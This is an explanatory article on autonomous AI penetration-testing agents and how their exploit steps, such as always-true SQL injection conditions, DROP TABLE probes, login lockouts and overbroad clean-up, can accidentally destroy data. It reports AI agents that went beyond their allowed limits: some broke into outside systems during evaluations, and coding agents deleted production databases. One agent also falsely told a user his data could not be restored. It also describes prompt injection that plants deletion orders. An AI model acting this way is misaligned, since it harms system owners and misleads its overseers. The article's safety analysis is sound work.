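# Accidental destructive actions by autonomous agents during exploitation

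## What is an exploiting agent, and what counts as an accidental destructive action?

An exploiting agent is an AI model that attacks computer systems to find and use security flaws. It runs a command against a target, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command. Companies run such agents against their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. An agent with enough access to prove a flaw exists often has enough access to destroy data, and it can do so without anyone intending it.

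Take a web shop whose owner has ordered a test. The agent discovers that the page for uploading product pictures also accepts a small program, and that the shop's server will run it. It sends a command that prints the name of the account it is running under, and the name comes back. The report to the owner needed nothing more, because an outsider has now demonstrably run a command on the server. But the agent carries on, and a few commands later it deletes the customer database. The shop is offline until someone restores a backup, if there is a backup, and the flaw is no better proven than it was before. (The example is invented. Real incidents come later.)

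### The test the owner ordered

The owner ordered a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to seeing a doctor for a health check, so that high blood pressure can be treated before it does harm. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because a penetration test does something close to causing a small harm to show that a larger one is possible, and a health check doesn't.

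*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a security test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers don't touch the target during planning. During discovery, which most testers call reconnaissance, they collect addresses, open network ports and software versions, and compare them with lists of known flaws. This gives them a list of possible flaws in the target. In the attack phase, or exploitation, they check whether each flaw is real by trying to use it.

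A successful exploit rarely ends the test, because it often gives only partial access and testers go on to see how far that access reaches. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual next steps as privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into an administrator's) and lateral movement (going from one machine to the next). Testers may also install their own tools on the target, and they return to discovery after each new foothold. In the web shop, printing the account name completed the exploitation. The database was lost in the steps that followed, where it is much less obvious when to stop.

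Damage has long been a concern in security testing. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test may damage systems or leave them inoperable, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They also note that testers can plan to stop before an action that would cause damage. This assumes that testers can predict what a command will do before running it.

Written agreements set the other limits. The scope of a test is the set of systems and techniques that the owner has authorised. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* ranks defining the scope among the most important and most overlooked parts of a test. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may do, when, and whom they call if something breaks. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, this agreement lets the team carry out defined activities "without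 the need for additional permissions". The British government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells public bodies to have outside testers agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service. Under the British scheme for testing government systems, the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* makes one team leader accountable for each test and contactable throughout. These rules assume that people will notice when something has gone wrong. Standing permission is sensible for a human team, which will hesitate before typing something drastic, but when the team is a program, it can mean that nobody considers the individual step at all.

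The harm also depends heavily on which copy of the system the testers attack. Production is the live system that real users depend on, and staging is a copy the owner keeps for trying things out. Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing on duplicates as one way to lower the risk. If the web shop's agent had been working on staging, the owner would have lost only an afternoon.

### Running commands on someone else's machine

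The flaw in the upload page gave the agent remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run one's own commands on another party's machine over a network. One of many ways to get RCE is the buffer overflow, which Scarfone and colleagues describe as a program failing to check the length of its input and an attacker using the excess to insert code. They note that the inserted code runs with the privileges of the exploited program, which are often an administrator's. A web shop's software has to add customers, change their addresses and remove closed accounts, so anyone who can run commands with its privileges can usually do the same. The access that proves the flaw exists is therefore usually enough to delete customers.

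SQL injection works through the database instead. SQL is the language in which applications put queries to most databases, and SQL injection is a flaw that lets input sent to an application become part of a command to its database. OWASP's *SQL Injection*, a reference page from a non-profit body that catalogues web flaws, has a worked example. An application builds a query that asks for items belonging to the user "wiley" whose name matches whatever wiley types in. Instead of a name, wiley types:

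`name' OR 'a'='a`

The quotation mark closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as a condition. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is always true and the database returns everyone's items. So far wiley has only read data. But on database servers that accept several statements at once, the same flaw can be used to delete data. OWASP notes that in some cases it can also be used to run commands on the underlying operating system, which turns the SQL injection into remote code execution.

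### The loop

Early AI assistants for exploitation could not break anything by themselves. PentestGPT, one of the first, reasoned about attacks in text while a human operator ran the commands and pasted back the results, according to He and colleagues. In an agent, software around the model replaces the operator. It sends each command to the target, returns the output to the model as text, and prompts the model for the next command until the model reports a finding or runs out of time.

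AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published one turn of such a loop from its own testing agent. The model wrote a comment noting that version 2.2.0 of an add-on called HT Mega has a known flaw that lets outsiders raise their own privileges. It then issued a command that requested the site's registration page and displayed the first ten lines of the reply, to check whether sign-up was open. The command was careful and only read data, but nothing about the loop required that. The surrounding software would have delivered a deletion in the same way unless somebody had built in a check. AWS also points out that its agent's output can vary between runs, so a harmless run against a target is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

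### Three conditions

An accidental destructive action is a step by an exploiting agent that does damage, that its principal did not want, and that the agent did not take in order to do harm.

Damage here means deleting or corrupting data, or making data or a service unavailable, even if someone can later undo it, though having a backup can make the damage less serious. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives two examples of commands that a testing agent should never be able to run: `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table from a database, and `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it without a confirmation prompt.

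The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the shop's owner and any firm the owner hired. The owner wanted an attack but not necessarily its worst possible result, so authorisation of the test doesn't settle the second condition.

The third condition is met when nobody gave the agent a harmful goal and nothing in its written reasoning or pattern of commands points to one. This doesn't require a theory of machine intentions. Written reasoning can mislead, so the judgement is fallible, as it is with people. IBM's experts apply a similar reading in *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem*, where they judge that models in recent hacking tests were aggressively pursuing their assigned goals and had not spontaneously decided to attack.

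Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates "mistakes", which are harms with no adversary behind them, from misuse by people and misalignment of the AI itself. Google DeepMind expects mistakes to be much less likely than the other two to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. That may be right for AI in general, but it fits exploiting agents less well because their normal work is making other people's systems do things they were never meant to do.

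### Four cases at the edge

Clients sometimes approve a deletion. For example, a shop might create a dummy order to test whether an intruder could delete it without setting off an alarm. If the agent deletes only the dummy, the second condition isn't met and there is no accident. But the approval covers only that order, so if the agent's command deletes every order in the table, the loss of the others counts as an accident. Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails* describes a product that requires an explicit human decision before any write to a production database, though a person can approve a command without understanding what it will do.

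An agent can go out of scope without damaging anything. Suppose it moves from the shop's server into the systems of the shop's payment processor, reads a list of files and leaves. The payment processor would have good reason to be angry, and the shop may have a legal problem, but the intrusion doesn't meet the first condition because the agent damaged nothing. XBOW, which sells autonomous penetration tests, also lists destructive and out-of-scope actions separately in *Safety Guardrails in Autonomous Security Testing*. A barrier that keeps an agent inside the authorised network would have prevented this intrusion, but it would not have protected the customer database, which was in scope.

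The hardest case is a deletion ordered by hidden malicious text. Suppose someone has planted a line on the shop's server telling any AI that reads it to clear the database before continuing, and the agent complies. This is prompt injection, which TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* describes as hiding instructions inside content that a model will process. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that this works because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The NCSC calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". DeepMind's "mistakes" would exclude this case because there is an adversary. Under the three conditions it counts as an accident, because the intent to harm belonged to the person who planted the text and the agent took the line for part of its job. If the text had given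 the agent an openly destructive goal and the agent had adopted it, the third condition would fail and the result would be sabotage. If injected deletions count as accidents, an accident rate measured on targets without planted text will not cover them, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works.

An agent can also cause an outage by sending too many requests. Suppose it tries ten thousand web addresses in a minute to see which exist, and the shop's server stops answering customers. No single request did any damage, and nothing is missing when the server comes back. If the whole burst is treated as one step, it still counts as an accidental destructive action, because it made the service unavailable and nobody wanted that. Human testers have long planned for this. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limit a security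 firm's testers to one password guess per account per hour. Agents can produce a lot of traffic when nobody sets such a limit. Willison (2026) reports that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, found "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to one of its services while investigating unauthorised agent activity. Those agents were not carrying out a test for Wikimedia, so the episode only illustrates the volume of traffic.

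### Who runs them

Security companies sell exploiting agents as a service, cloud providers have begun to offer them, and AI laboratories use them to evaluate how well their models can hack. AWS has announced a public preview of its agent, which belongs to a class of agents that AWS says can work autonomously for hours or days. The agent attempts each exploit, then has separate validators, some of them also AI agents, confirm the finding by exploiting it again. This helps prevent false reports, but it also subjects the same weakness to more than one attack.

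Some of these systems run without a person approving each step. Goldman (2026) reported in March, in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, that RunSybil's agent continuously finds and exploits flaws in live applications with no human in the loop, for customers that include Notion and Cursor. The handbook by Scarfone and colleagues, written for human testers, suggested that one penetration test a year might be enough, partly because of the test's possible impact. XBOW's product page lists human approval as an option for the first run. The Cloud Security Alliance, by contrast, says that such a system must not be fully autonomous and that a human must approve any action that is ambiguous or high-risk, or that follows a successful exploit. Under that rule, the web shop's agent would have needed approval before continuing.

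Research on AI penetration testing has also grown quickly. Of the 81 papers He et al. collected, 2 date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 up to June.

Figures on commercial use come mostly from the companies themselves. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) wrote on 2 March that XBOW tests real production systems every day, and that over two years its agents had submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. People reviewed the findings before submission but did not help discover or exploit the vulnerabilities. These claims are XBOW's own, and the post ends by inviting readers to start a test. The total counts findings, and a single finding can take many commands (one of XBOW's needed a chain of 48 steps). Ziegler does not say how many commands the agents ran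 or how many of those did damage.

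## How can a single exploit step destroy data?

In a 48-step chain like the one XBOW reported, one bad step is enough to lose a database. That step can look much like the others and may not contain an instruction to delete anything. It does damage mostly because the agent is acting with someone else's access rights.

### Inherited privilege

Most automation works within limits that its owner sets in advance. If the web shop runs a nightly script that counts orders, the owner can give the script a database account that can only read orders. Then even a badly written script can't delete them.

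An exploiting agent can get into the shop's database even if its operator gives it no passwords for the shop. Once the agent uses the flaw in the upload page, its commands run as part of the shop's web server, with the web server's rights. The shop's software needs a password to open the database, and often keeps it in a settings file next to its own code. The web server can read that file, so the agent can too, and within a few commands it can log in to the database with the shop's own account.

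The agent inherits the privileges of the program it entered, so the damage it can do is limited only by what the shop's developers allowed their own software to do. They may have granted those privileges years ago, for convenience. The operator usually can't look them up before the test, and discovering them is part of what the owner is paying for.

SQL injection likewise gives the agent the application's privileges, because the injected text reaches the database over the application's own connection. According to the documentation for ZAP, a free web application scanner, a successful injection can delete data, run operating-system commands, shut down the database server or read files stored on it. How much of this is possible depends on the database account the application uses. If that account can't drop tables, the injection can't either, unless the agent finds an account with more privileges.

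When an ordinary AI agent deletes something it should not have had access to, someone can usually fix the problem by giving its account fewer permissions. An exploiting agent succeeds by gaining permissions nobody gave it, so it can do more damage as it succeeds.

### The always-true condition

In the earlier example of SQL injection, wiley made the database return everyone's items, but he only read data. The same trick can also destroy data. Suppose the shop's `orders` table has four rows:

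| id | customer | status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | paid |
| 2 | Ben | paid |
| 3 | Chloe | sent |
| 4 | Dev | sent |

When Chloe opens her order, her browser sends the number 3 and the shop puts it into a query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 3`

`SELECT` reads rows, and `WHERE` gives the condition that a row must meet. The database checks the condition against each row and returns only Chloe's order. A tester who suspects SQL injection sends `3 OR 1=1` instead, and the query becomes:

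`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 3 OR 1=1`

The database checks each row again. For Ada's order, `id = 3` is false but `1=1` is true, and an OR condition is true if either half is. The same is true of Ben's and Dev's orders. The query returns all four orders, so the tester has found the flaw, and nothing in the table has changed.

But the shop also has a page for cancelling an order and another for deleting one, and both of these put the number into a query as well. This is what happens with each:

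| Start of the query | Tester sends `3` | Tester sends `3 OR 1=1` |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders` | returns Chloe's order | returns all four orders |
| `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'` | cancels Chloe's order | cancels all four orders |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | deletes Chloe's order | deletes all four orders |

The input in the last column is the same every time. With four million orders it would still be the same eight characters.

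Avoiding the cancel and delete pages helps, but a tester usually can't see the queries behind a page, and one page can run several. PortSwigger, a company that makes web-security tools, warns in its tutorial *SQL injection* that applications commonly use data from one request in several queries, so a condition that looks harmless where the tester put it may also reach an `UPDATE` or a `DELETE`. For example, the page that displays an order might also mark it as viewed. The same tutorial lists `OR 1=1` among the standard ways to detect SQL injection, and an agent could easily learn the technique from material like this without learning the warning.

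Reading the reply doesn't reliably help either. In blind SQL injection, the application doesn't show the query's results, so the page may look normal even after the query has emptied a table. In second-order injection, the application stores the input safely but later puts it into a query unsafely while handling a different request. Suppose an agent registers a customer whose name contains an always-true condition, with no immediate effect. The next day, when the agent may already have finished its report, an employee opens a page that removes inactive customers. The page builds its query from the stored name and deletes every customer.

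A tester can also widen a condition without making it always true. In many databases, two hyphens start a comment, and the database ignores the rest of the line. PortSwigger gives an example in which this reveals a shop's hidden products by cutting off the part of the query that hides them. If a query deletes orders where the status is "sent" and the customer is Chloe, input that ends the condition after "sent" and comments out the rest would delete every customer's sent orders. A filter that looked only for `OR 1=1` would miss this input.

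A tester can often still confirm a SQL injection flaw by other means, such as making the database pause for a few seconds.

### Testing a permission by using it

Once a tester has found a SQL injection, the owner will want to know how bad it is, including whether an attacker could delete data as well as read it. On a database server that accepts several statements at once, an agent could find out by adding `DROP TABLE orders` to its input. If the application's account isn't allowed to drop tables, the database returns an error and no data is lost. Otherwise, the agent confirms that an attacker could delete data by deleting the orders table itself.

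Testing whether one customer can access another's data carries the same risk. To find out whether one customer can delete another's saved address, an agent might log in as the first customer and send a request to delete the second's address. If the agent is right about the flaw, the request confirms it by deleting the address, whereas a secure shop would reject the request and lose nothing.

*A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents*, from the penetration testing company Sprocket Security, points out that a `SELECT` is enough to prove SQL injection, so an agent doesn't need to drop a table. It uses "maximized exploitation" for the failure in which an agent exploits a flaw as far as it can instead of as far as the proof requires. The paper is right about what it takes to prove that the flaw exists, but an agent has a reason to keep going when people instruct it to demonstrate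 the greatest possible impact.

### Crashes and lockouts

Some exploits work by corrupting a program's memory. In a buffer overflow, input that is too long for the space reserved for it overwrites adjacent memory. To make the program run the inserted code, the attacker has to predict the layout of that memory, which can differ between versions of the same program. If the prediction is wrong, the program may try to run meaningless data and crash.

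If the shop's program crashes, the site is down until something restarts it, and any data the program kept only in memory is lost. The agent may see only a closed connection. If it treats this as a network error and tries again, it can crash the service again as soon as the service restarts.

Password guessing can lock people out without crashing anything. Suppose the shop locks an account after five wrong passwords, and the agent tries five common passwords on each of 2,000 accounts. A program can make those 10,000 guesses in minutes, and afterwards nearly all of those customers are unable to log in. Praetorian's hourly limit on guesses is meant to prevent this.

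The usual security advice changes where a lockout would be dangerous. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that run physical machinery, applies limits on failed logins to accounts that operators don't need for continuous operation. As alternatives to a lockout, it suggests recording failed attempts and alerting security staff. An agent that finds an account without a lockout may report a weakness, but the lockout could have been left off deliberately so that operators don't lose control of a plant.

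Login traffic can also overload the whole service. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho gave four AI models thirty minutes each to look for flaws in a simulated business website that excessive login attempts could overload. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the site still worked for a normal user. The site passed every check with three of the models, but only 65% with Claude Haiku. The score doesn't show which requests caused the failures, and each model had only one run, so ranking the models on this result would be unwise. It does show that an agent made a site unavailable while looking for flaws under written rules of engagement.

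### Business actions

A request to a web application can have effects outside the database. An online shop's checkout, for example, charges a card and sends the warehouse a packing order, and its contact form emails a member of staff. An agent testing these pages for flaws will typically submit each form many times with slightly different input, and every submission the shop accepts can trigger a real charge, packing order or email. Sprocket Security gives a similar example of excessive testing, in which an agent sends hundreds of test inputs through a form that reaches real users.

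An agent can cause damage without finding a flaw. If it submits two hundred well-formed orders for the same sofa, the form records each one as its developers intended, and a security filter that looks for malicious commands may not block any of them.

An agent can delete data just by following links. By convention, web browsers use GET requests to fetch pages and other kinds of request to change things, but some applications put a "delete" button behind an ordinary link, which sends a GET request. During reconnaissance, agents often map a site by following every link they find. In an online shop with such links, an agent logged in as an administrator would delete one product after another while appearing only to read pages.

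Sprocket Security would allow agents to use data-writing request types only on test data they created themselves. The rule is sensible, but a check based only on request type would miss a link that deletes data.

### Clean-up that removes too much

At the end of a test, the agent should remove whatever it left on the target, such as uploaded programs and dummy accounts, because a real attacker could use them. Deleting things is therefore part of the job at this stage, and a mistaken deletion looks much like a correct one.

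The usual problem is a deletion that covers more than what the agent created. Suppose the agent uploaded a small program to the shop's picture folder. If it empties the folder instead of removing that one file, it also deletes every product picture in the shop. Similarly, an agent that created customers called test1, test2 and test3 might delete every customer whose name starts with "test". This works on a practice system, but on a live one it may also remove an account that the shop's developers use, or a customer called Testa.

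An agent is more likely to delete by name pattern after a long test, when it no longer has a complete list of what it created. Deleting by exact name would be safer, but it requires a log of those names.

An agent can also destroy data while trying to undo its own changes. If it saves a copy of a settings file before changing it and later restores that copy, it erases any edits an employee made in the meantime. Restoring a copy of the database made at the start of the test would erase every order placed since then.

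An agent can also run a cleanup command on the wrong machine. It has its own working machine and one or more targets, and it may send commands to all of them through similar-looking tools. A command that clears a temporary folder on its own machine can delete something important on a target.

### Fragile industrial equipment

A stray message from an unknown machine sometimes disrupts industrial computers, though office computers generally tolerate it. NIST's guide records three accidents during scans and tests run by people, long before anyone used AI agents for this work.

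A ping sweep alone caused two incidents. It sends a short message to every address on a network to see which machines answer. During a sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, one arm whose controller had been on standby became active and swung 180 degrees. At a chip factory, someone ran a sweep to inventory the machines on the network. It hung the system that controlled production and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are made.

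In the third accident, consultants hired to test a natural gas utility's office network carelessly strayed into a part of the network with a direct connection to the pipeline control system. The test locked up that system, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

NIST took all three stories from Duggan (2005), *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories report. Duggan adds that a person was in the room with the robotic arm, but out of its reach. He names no companies and gives no dates. NIST's *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* had already repeated the stories in 2011, so their appearance in several official documents shouldn't make anyone more confident in them. They are decent evidence that this can happen, but they don't show how often it does.

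The explanation is plausible, though. According to Duggan, industrial equipment stays in service much longer than office equipment, so ordinary test traffic can overwhelm its slow networks and generations-old processors. Its software also serves one narrow purpose, so sloppy programming can go unnoticed through years of regular use and then fail when a scanner sends something unusual.

NIST's newer guide describes a supporting case from outside security testing. In 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after two water pumps failed. The controllers involved had stopped responding, and later tests showed that they crashed under too much network traffic.

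Rebooting such equipment is also riskier, so an exploit that crashes and restarts a machine might be only a nuisance at the web shop but cause a fire elsewhere. In another case in the guide, a security patch and the reboot that came with it stopped a large engineering oven at NASA, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

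A safeguard that begins at exploitation would not cover the two ping sweeps, because a sweep is part of discovery, which testers tend to consider safe. An agent that needed human approval only after its first successful exploit could have made the robotic arm swing without asking anyone.

Ho's project also included a simulated water-treatment plant, where the regular checks covered whether the service worked and whether chemical levels stayed safe. Claude Haiku's run passed only 17% of the checks and included one unsafe change to the state of the plant. The other three models passed every check and made no unsafe changes. But Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten known flaws, and none of the others found more than two, so their better results may partly reflect how little they managed to do. Each model again had a single run, in a sandbox.

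### Why some damage is permanent

A program can group several database statements into a transaction, which stays provisional until the program sends `COMMIT`. If it sends `ROLLBACK` instead, the database discards the changes. An agent that deleted the wrong rows inside an open transaction could, in principle, get them back.

Whether this works for a whole table depends on the product. MySQL's manual page *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* lists dropping a table or a database, as well as `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which empties a table but keeps its structure. According to an older edition of the manual, these statements also end any open transaction as if the program had sent `COMMIT` first. So if an agent deletes some customer records, drops the orders table and then sends `ROLLBACK`, neither the customer records nor the orders come back.

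PostgreSQL can reverse dropping a table, though not dropping an entire database, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*. Pritchard (2001) demonstrated this in *DDLs in Transactions...?*, a message to a PostgreSQL mailing list. He dropped a table and rolled back, and the table was still there. When he dropped it again and committed, it was gone. In a similar demonstration on another PostgreSQL list, someone dropped a MySQL table and rolled back, but the rollback did not restore it.

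An exploiting agent will seldom benefit from the difference, because both databases normally commit each statement immediately unless the program has opened a transaction. In SQL injection, the agent's text is part of the application's query, so the application controls when to commit, and nothing prompts it to wait. PostgreSQL's undo therefore helps a careful person typing commands by hand more than it helps the web shop.

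Many companies also use replication, which keeps a second copy of the database on another server and repeats every change there as it happens. This protects against a broken disk or a fire in one building. It does little against a mistaken deletion, because the second server normally repeats that too, often within seconds. An owner who relies on the replica as a backup may therefore lose the data on both servers.

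A real backup is a copy from an earlier time, but it has to survive the accident that destroys the originals. If the shop's server saves its backups in a folder on its own disk, a command that deletes too much can delete them along with the originals. Moving the backups to another machine doesn't help much if the server has a password that allows deleting them there, because the agent gets that password when it takes over the server.

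Even a good backup may be too old or take too long to restore. Restoring last night's copy of a shop's data loses the orders placed today, even though those customers have already paid and have confirmation emails.

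## What has gone wrong so far, and why did the agents do it?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a security-testing agent destroying a customer's production data. This is only mildly reassuring, because penetration tests are usually confidential and owners who have restored their data from a backup have little reason to disclose the loss. The public record consists of a few findings about testing agents, a series of break-ins during AI companies' own evaluations in 2026, and some accidents with coding agents whose tasks didn't involve attacking anything.

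### Agents built for security testing

The case most similar to the web shop's accident involves AWS Security Agent, the testing agent whose careful request for a registration page appeared earlier. Researcher Richard Fan looked for flaws in the agent itself. He found that it sometimes used `DROP TABLE` to check for SQL injection, according to tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, a newsletter issue from March 2026. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), a later summary of the same work, adds that safer methods could have shown whether the flaw existed.

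AWS says it instructs the agent to extract the database's version number when it finds a SQL injection, instead of dropping a table. AWS's claim and Fan's can both be true, because an instruction makes a model less likely to do something but doesn't make it impossible. AWS warns that unintended effects can still occur and recommends testing before production. Its documentation is undated, so AWS may have written the instruction before Fan's test or in response to it.

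The seriousness of the finding depends on the table's name, which neither summary gives. If the agent tried to drop a table that didn't exist, the error message could have confirmed the flaw without any data being deleted. If it named a real table, only the application's limited privileges could have saved the data. Neither summary mentions a customer losing anything. But IANS reports that Fan also managed to point the agent at websites he didn't control, so a stray `DROP TABLE` could in principle have deleted the data of someone who had never ordered a test.

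In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, recalls a prototype agent from 2019, years before today's language-model agents. His co-founder ran it on his home network, where it found the administration page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. It then got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning machines outside the home network.

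Antani mentions no damage, but he told the story to argue that AI laboratories are making too much of their recent escapes, so he had little reason to dwell on what could have gone wrong. Nobody had chosen the machines in his story or knew what they did, and in Duggan's report a scan alone was enough to swing the robotic arm.

Axios also spoke to Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, about an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise, where contestants break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Armadin's agent reasoned that it might reach the flag by breaking out of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, and tried to. Peña reports no damage here either, but the attempt put the real system beneath the virtual machine at risk.

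### Break-ins during laboratory tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's systems during several hacking exercises set by AI laboratories. A break-in that damages nothing doesn't meet the three conditions for an accidental destructive action, and nobody had authorised these break-ins. The incidents are still useful evidence because the agents gained the kind of access that can be used to destroy data, and the laboratories have published some of the agents' written reasoning.

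The largest case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

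The agents don't appear to have deleted anything at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company was still assessing the effects on partners and customers, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents did copy private evaluation data into a public dataset, which deleted nothing but exposed the data in a way that restoring a backup can't undo.

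OpenAI's agents caused an outage at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. By 4 July, they had sent so much traffic to an internal software package service that it became unavailable. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July. This looks like an accidental destructive action, because the agents were using the service as an unauthorised message board and had no apparent reason to want it down.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, they did have access.

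The incident that Anthropic judged the most serious of the three involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise featured an invented company whose name matched a real website, and the model attacked that website. It extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

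In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly through SQL injection. The model had no way to determine what most of those machines controlled. SQL injection on an unfamiliar live application also carries all the risks of the always-true condition, and this company hadn't ordered a test.

Anthropic reports no deleted or corrupted data in any of the three incidents. When it published, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. This supports the report, because a company would probably notice if its database had been emptied. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation.

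Meta has also said that its agents compromised outside systems during testing. Axios reported that Meta was still investigating in August, but gave no details of what the agents touched or damaged.

### Coding agents that deleted live systems

Coding agents, which write and maintain software for its owners, have destroyed real data. Someone has already given them access, so they don't need to exploit a flaw, but like agents that do, they choose one command after another on systems that matter. The data-security company Cyera advertises its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* as covering 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, so the number calls for some caution.

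The best-known case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most public information about the agent's actions comes from a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

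In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Crane says the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It did this with an access token, which works like a password for programs. In a passage included in Evoke Security's *Blameless Postmortem*, Crane explains that his company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and had no idea it could also delete volumes.

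Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The production data and its backups were on the same volume, so a single request deleted both. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The reports disagree about the task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) calls it routine infrastructure optimisation and says the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". The misread command is probably a reporting mistake, because the agent said in a later statement, which Business Today prints at length, that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane also describes it as acting entirely on its own initiative.

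PocketOS was offline for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Live Science reports that its customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some couldn't find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars.

Accounts differ on how much data was recovered. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the latest restore point was months old and that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months. ITPro reports that Railway has since recovered the deleted data. ITPro's account may be the later one, since it also describes the blog post in which Railway set out its response. If Railway did recover everything, the loss was technically reversible, but that did little to help rental firms that had no booking records when customers arrived.

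An earlier case, in December 2025, involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, Kiro was dealing with a small bug in the dashboard where AWS customers track their spending, and it deleted the production environment to rebuild it from scratch. The dashboard went down for thirteen hours in one of AWS's regions in mainland China.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. *An AI Agent "Deleted Production" at Amazon* (Kao, 2026) reports that the company's stated remedy was mandatory peer review for production access. User error and the AI could both have been causes, because people decided to give Kiro the same access as the engineer it was working for and, according to Docker, Kiro chose to use that access for a deletion.

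In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

### The Morris worm

Automated exploitation was causing accidents decades before these incidents. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet by exploiting flaws in other people's computers. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show how poor their security was. He designed the program to use little of each computer's time so that nobody would notice it.

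Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to keep it out, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the check came back positive. He badly underestimated how often the copies would run this check. Seventy positive checks on one computer added about ten extra copies, and each of those tried to spread to other computers. The copies piled up until many computers slowed to a halt or crashed, though the worm didn't delete any files.

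Morris's mistake was in a number he picked before releasing the worm, and he couldn't correct it afterward. People who build agents to exploit systems can make the same sort of mistake. The agent can also make mistakes of its own, because it makes decisions of a kind the worm didn't.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Press coverage of PocketOS emphasized the agent's "confession". When the company's engineers confronted it, the agent said it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". It said it hadn't verified this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given.

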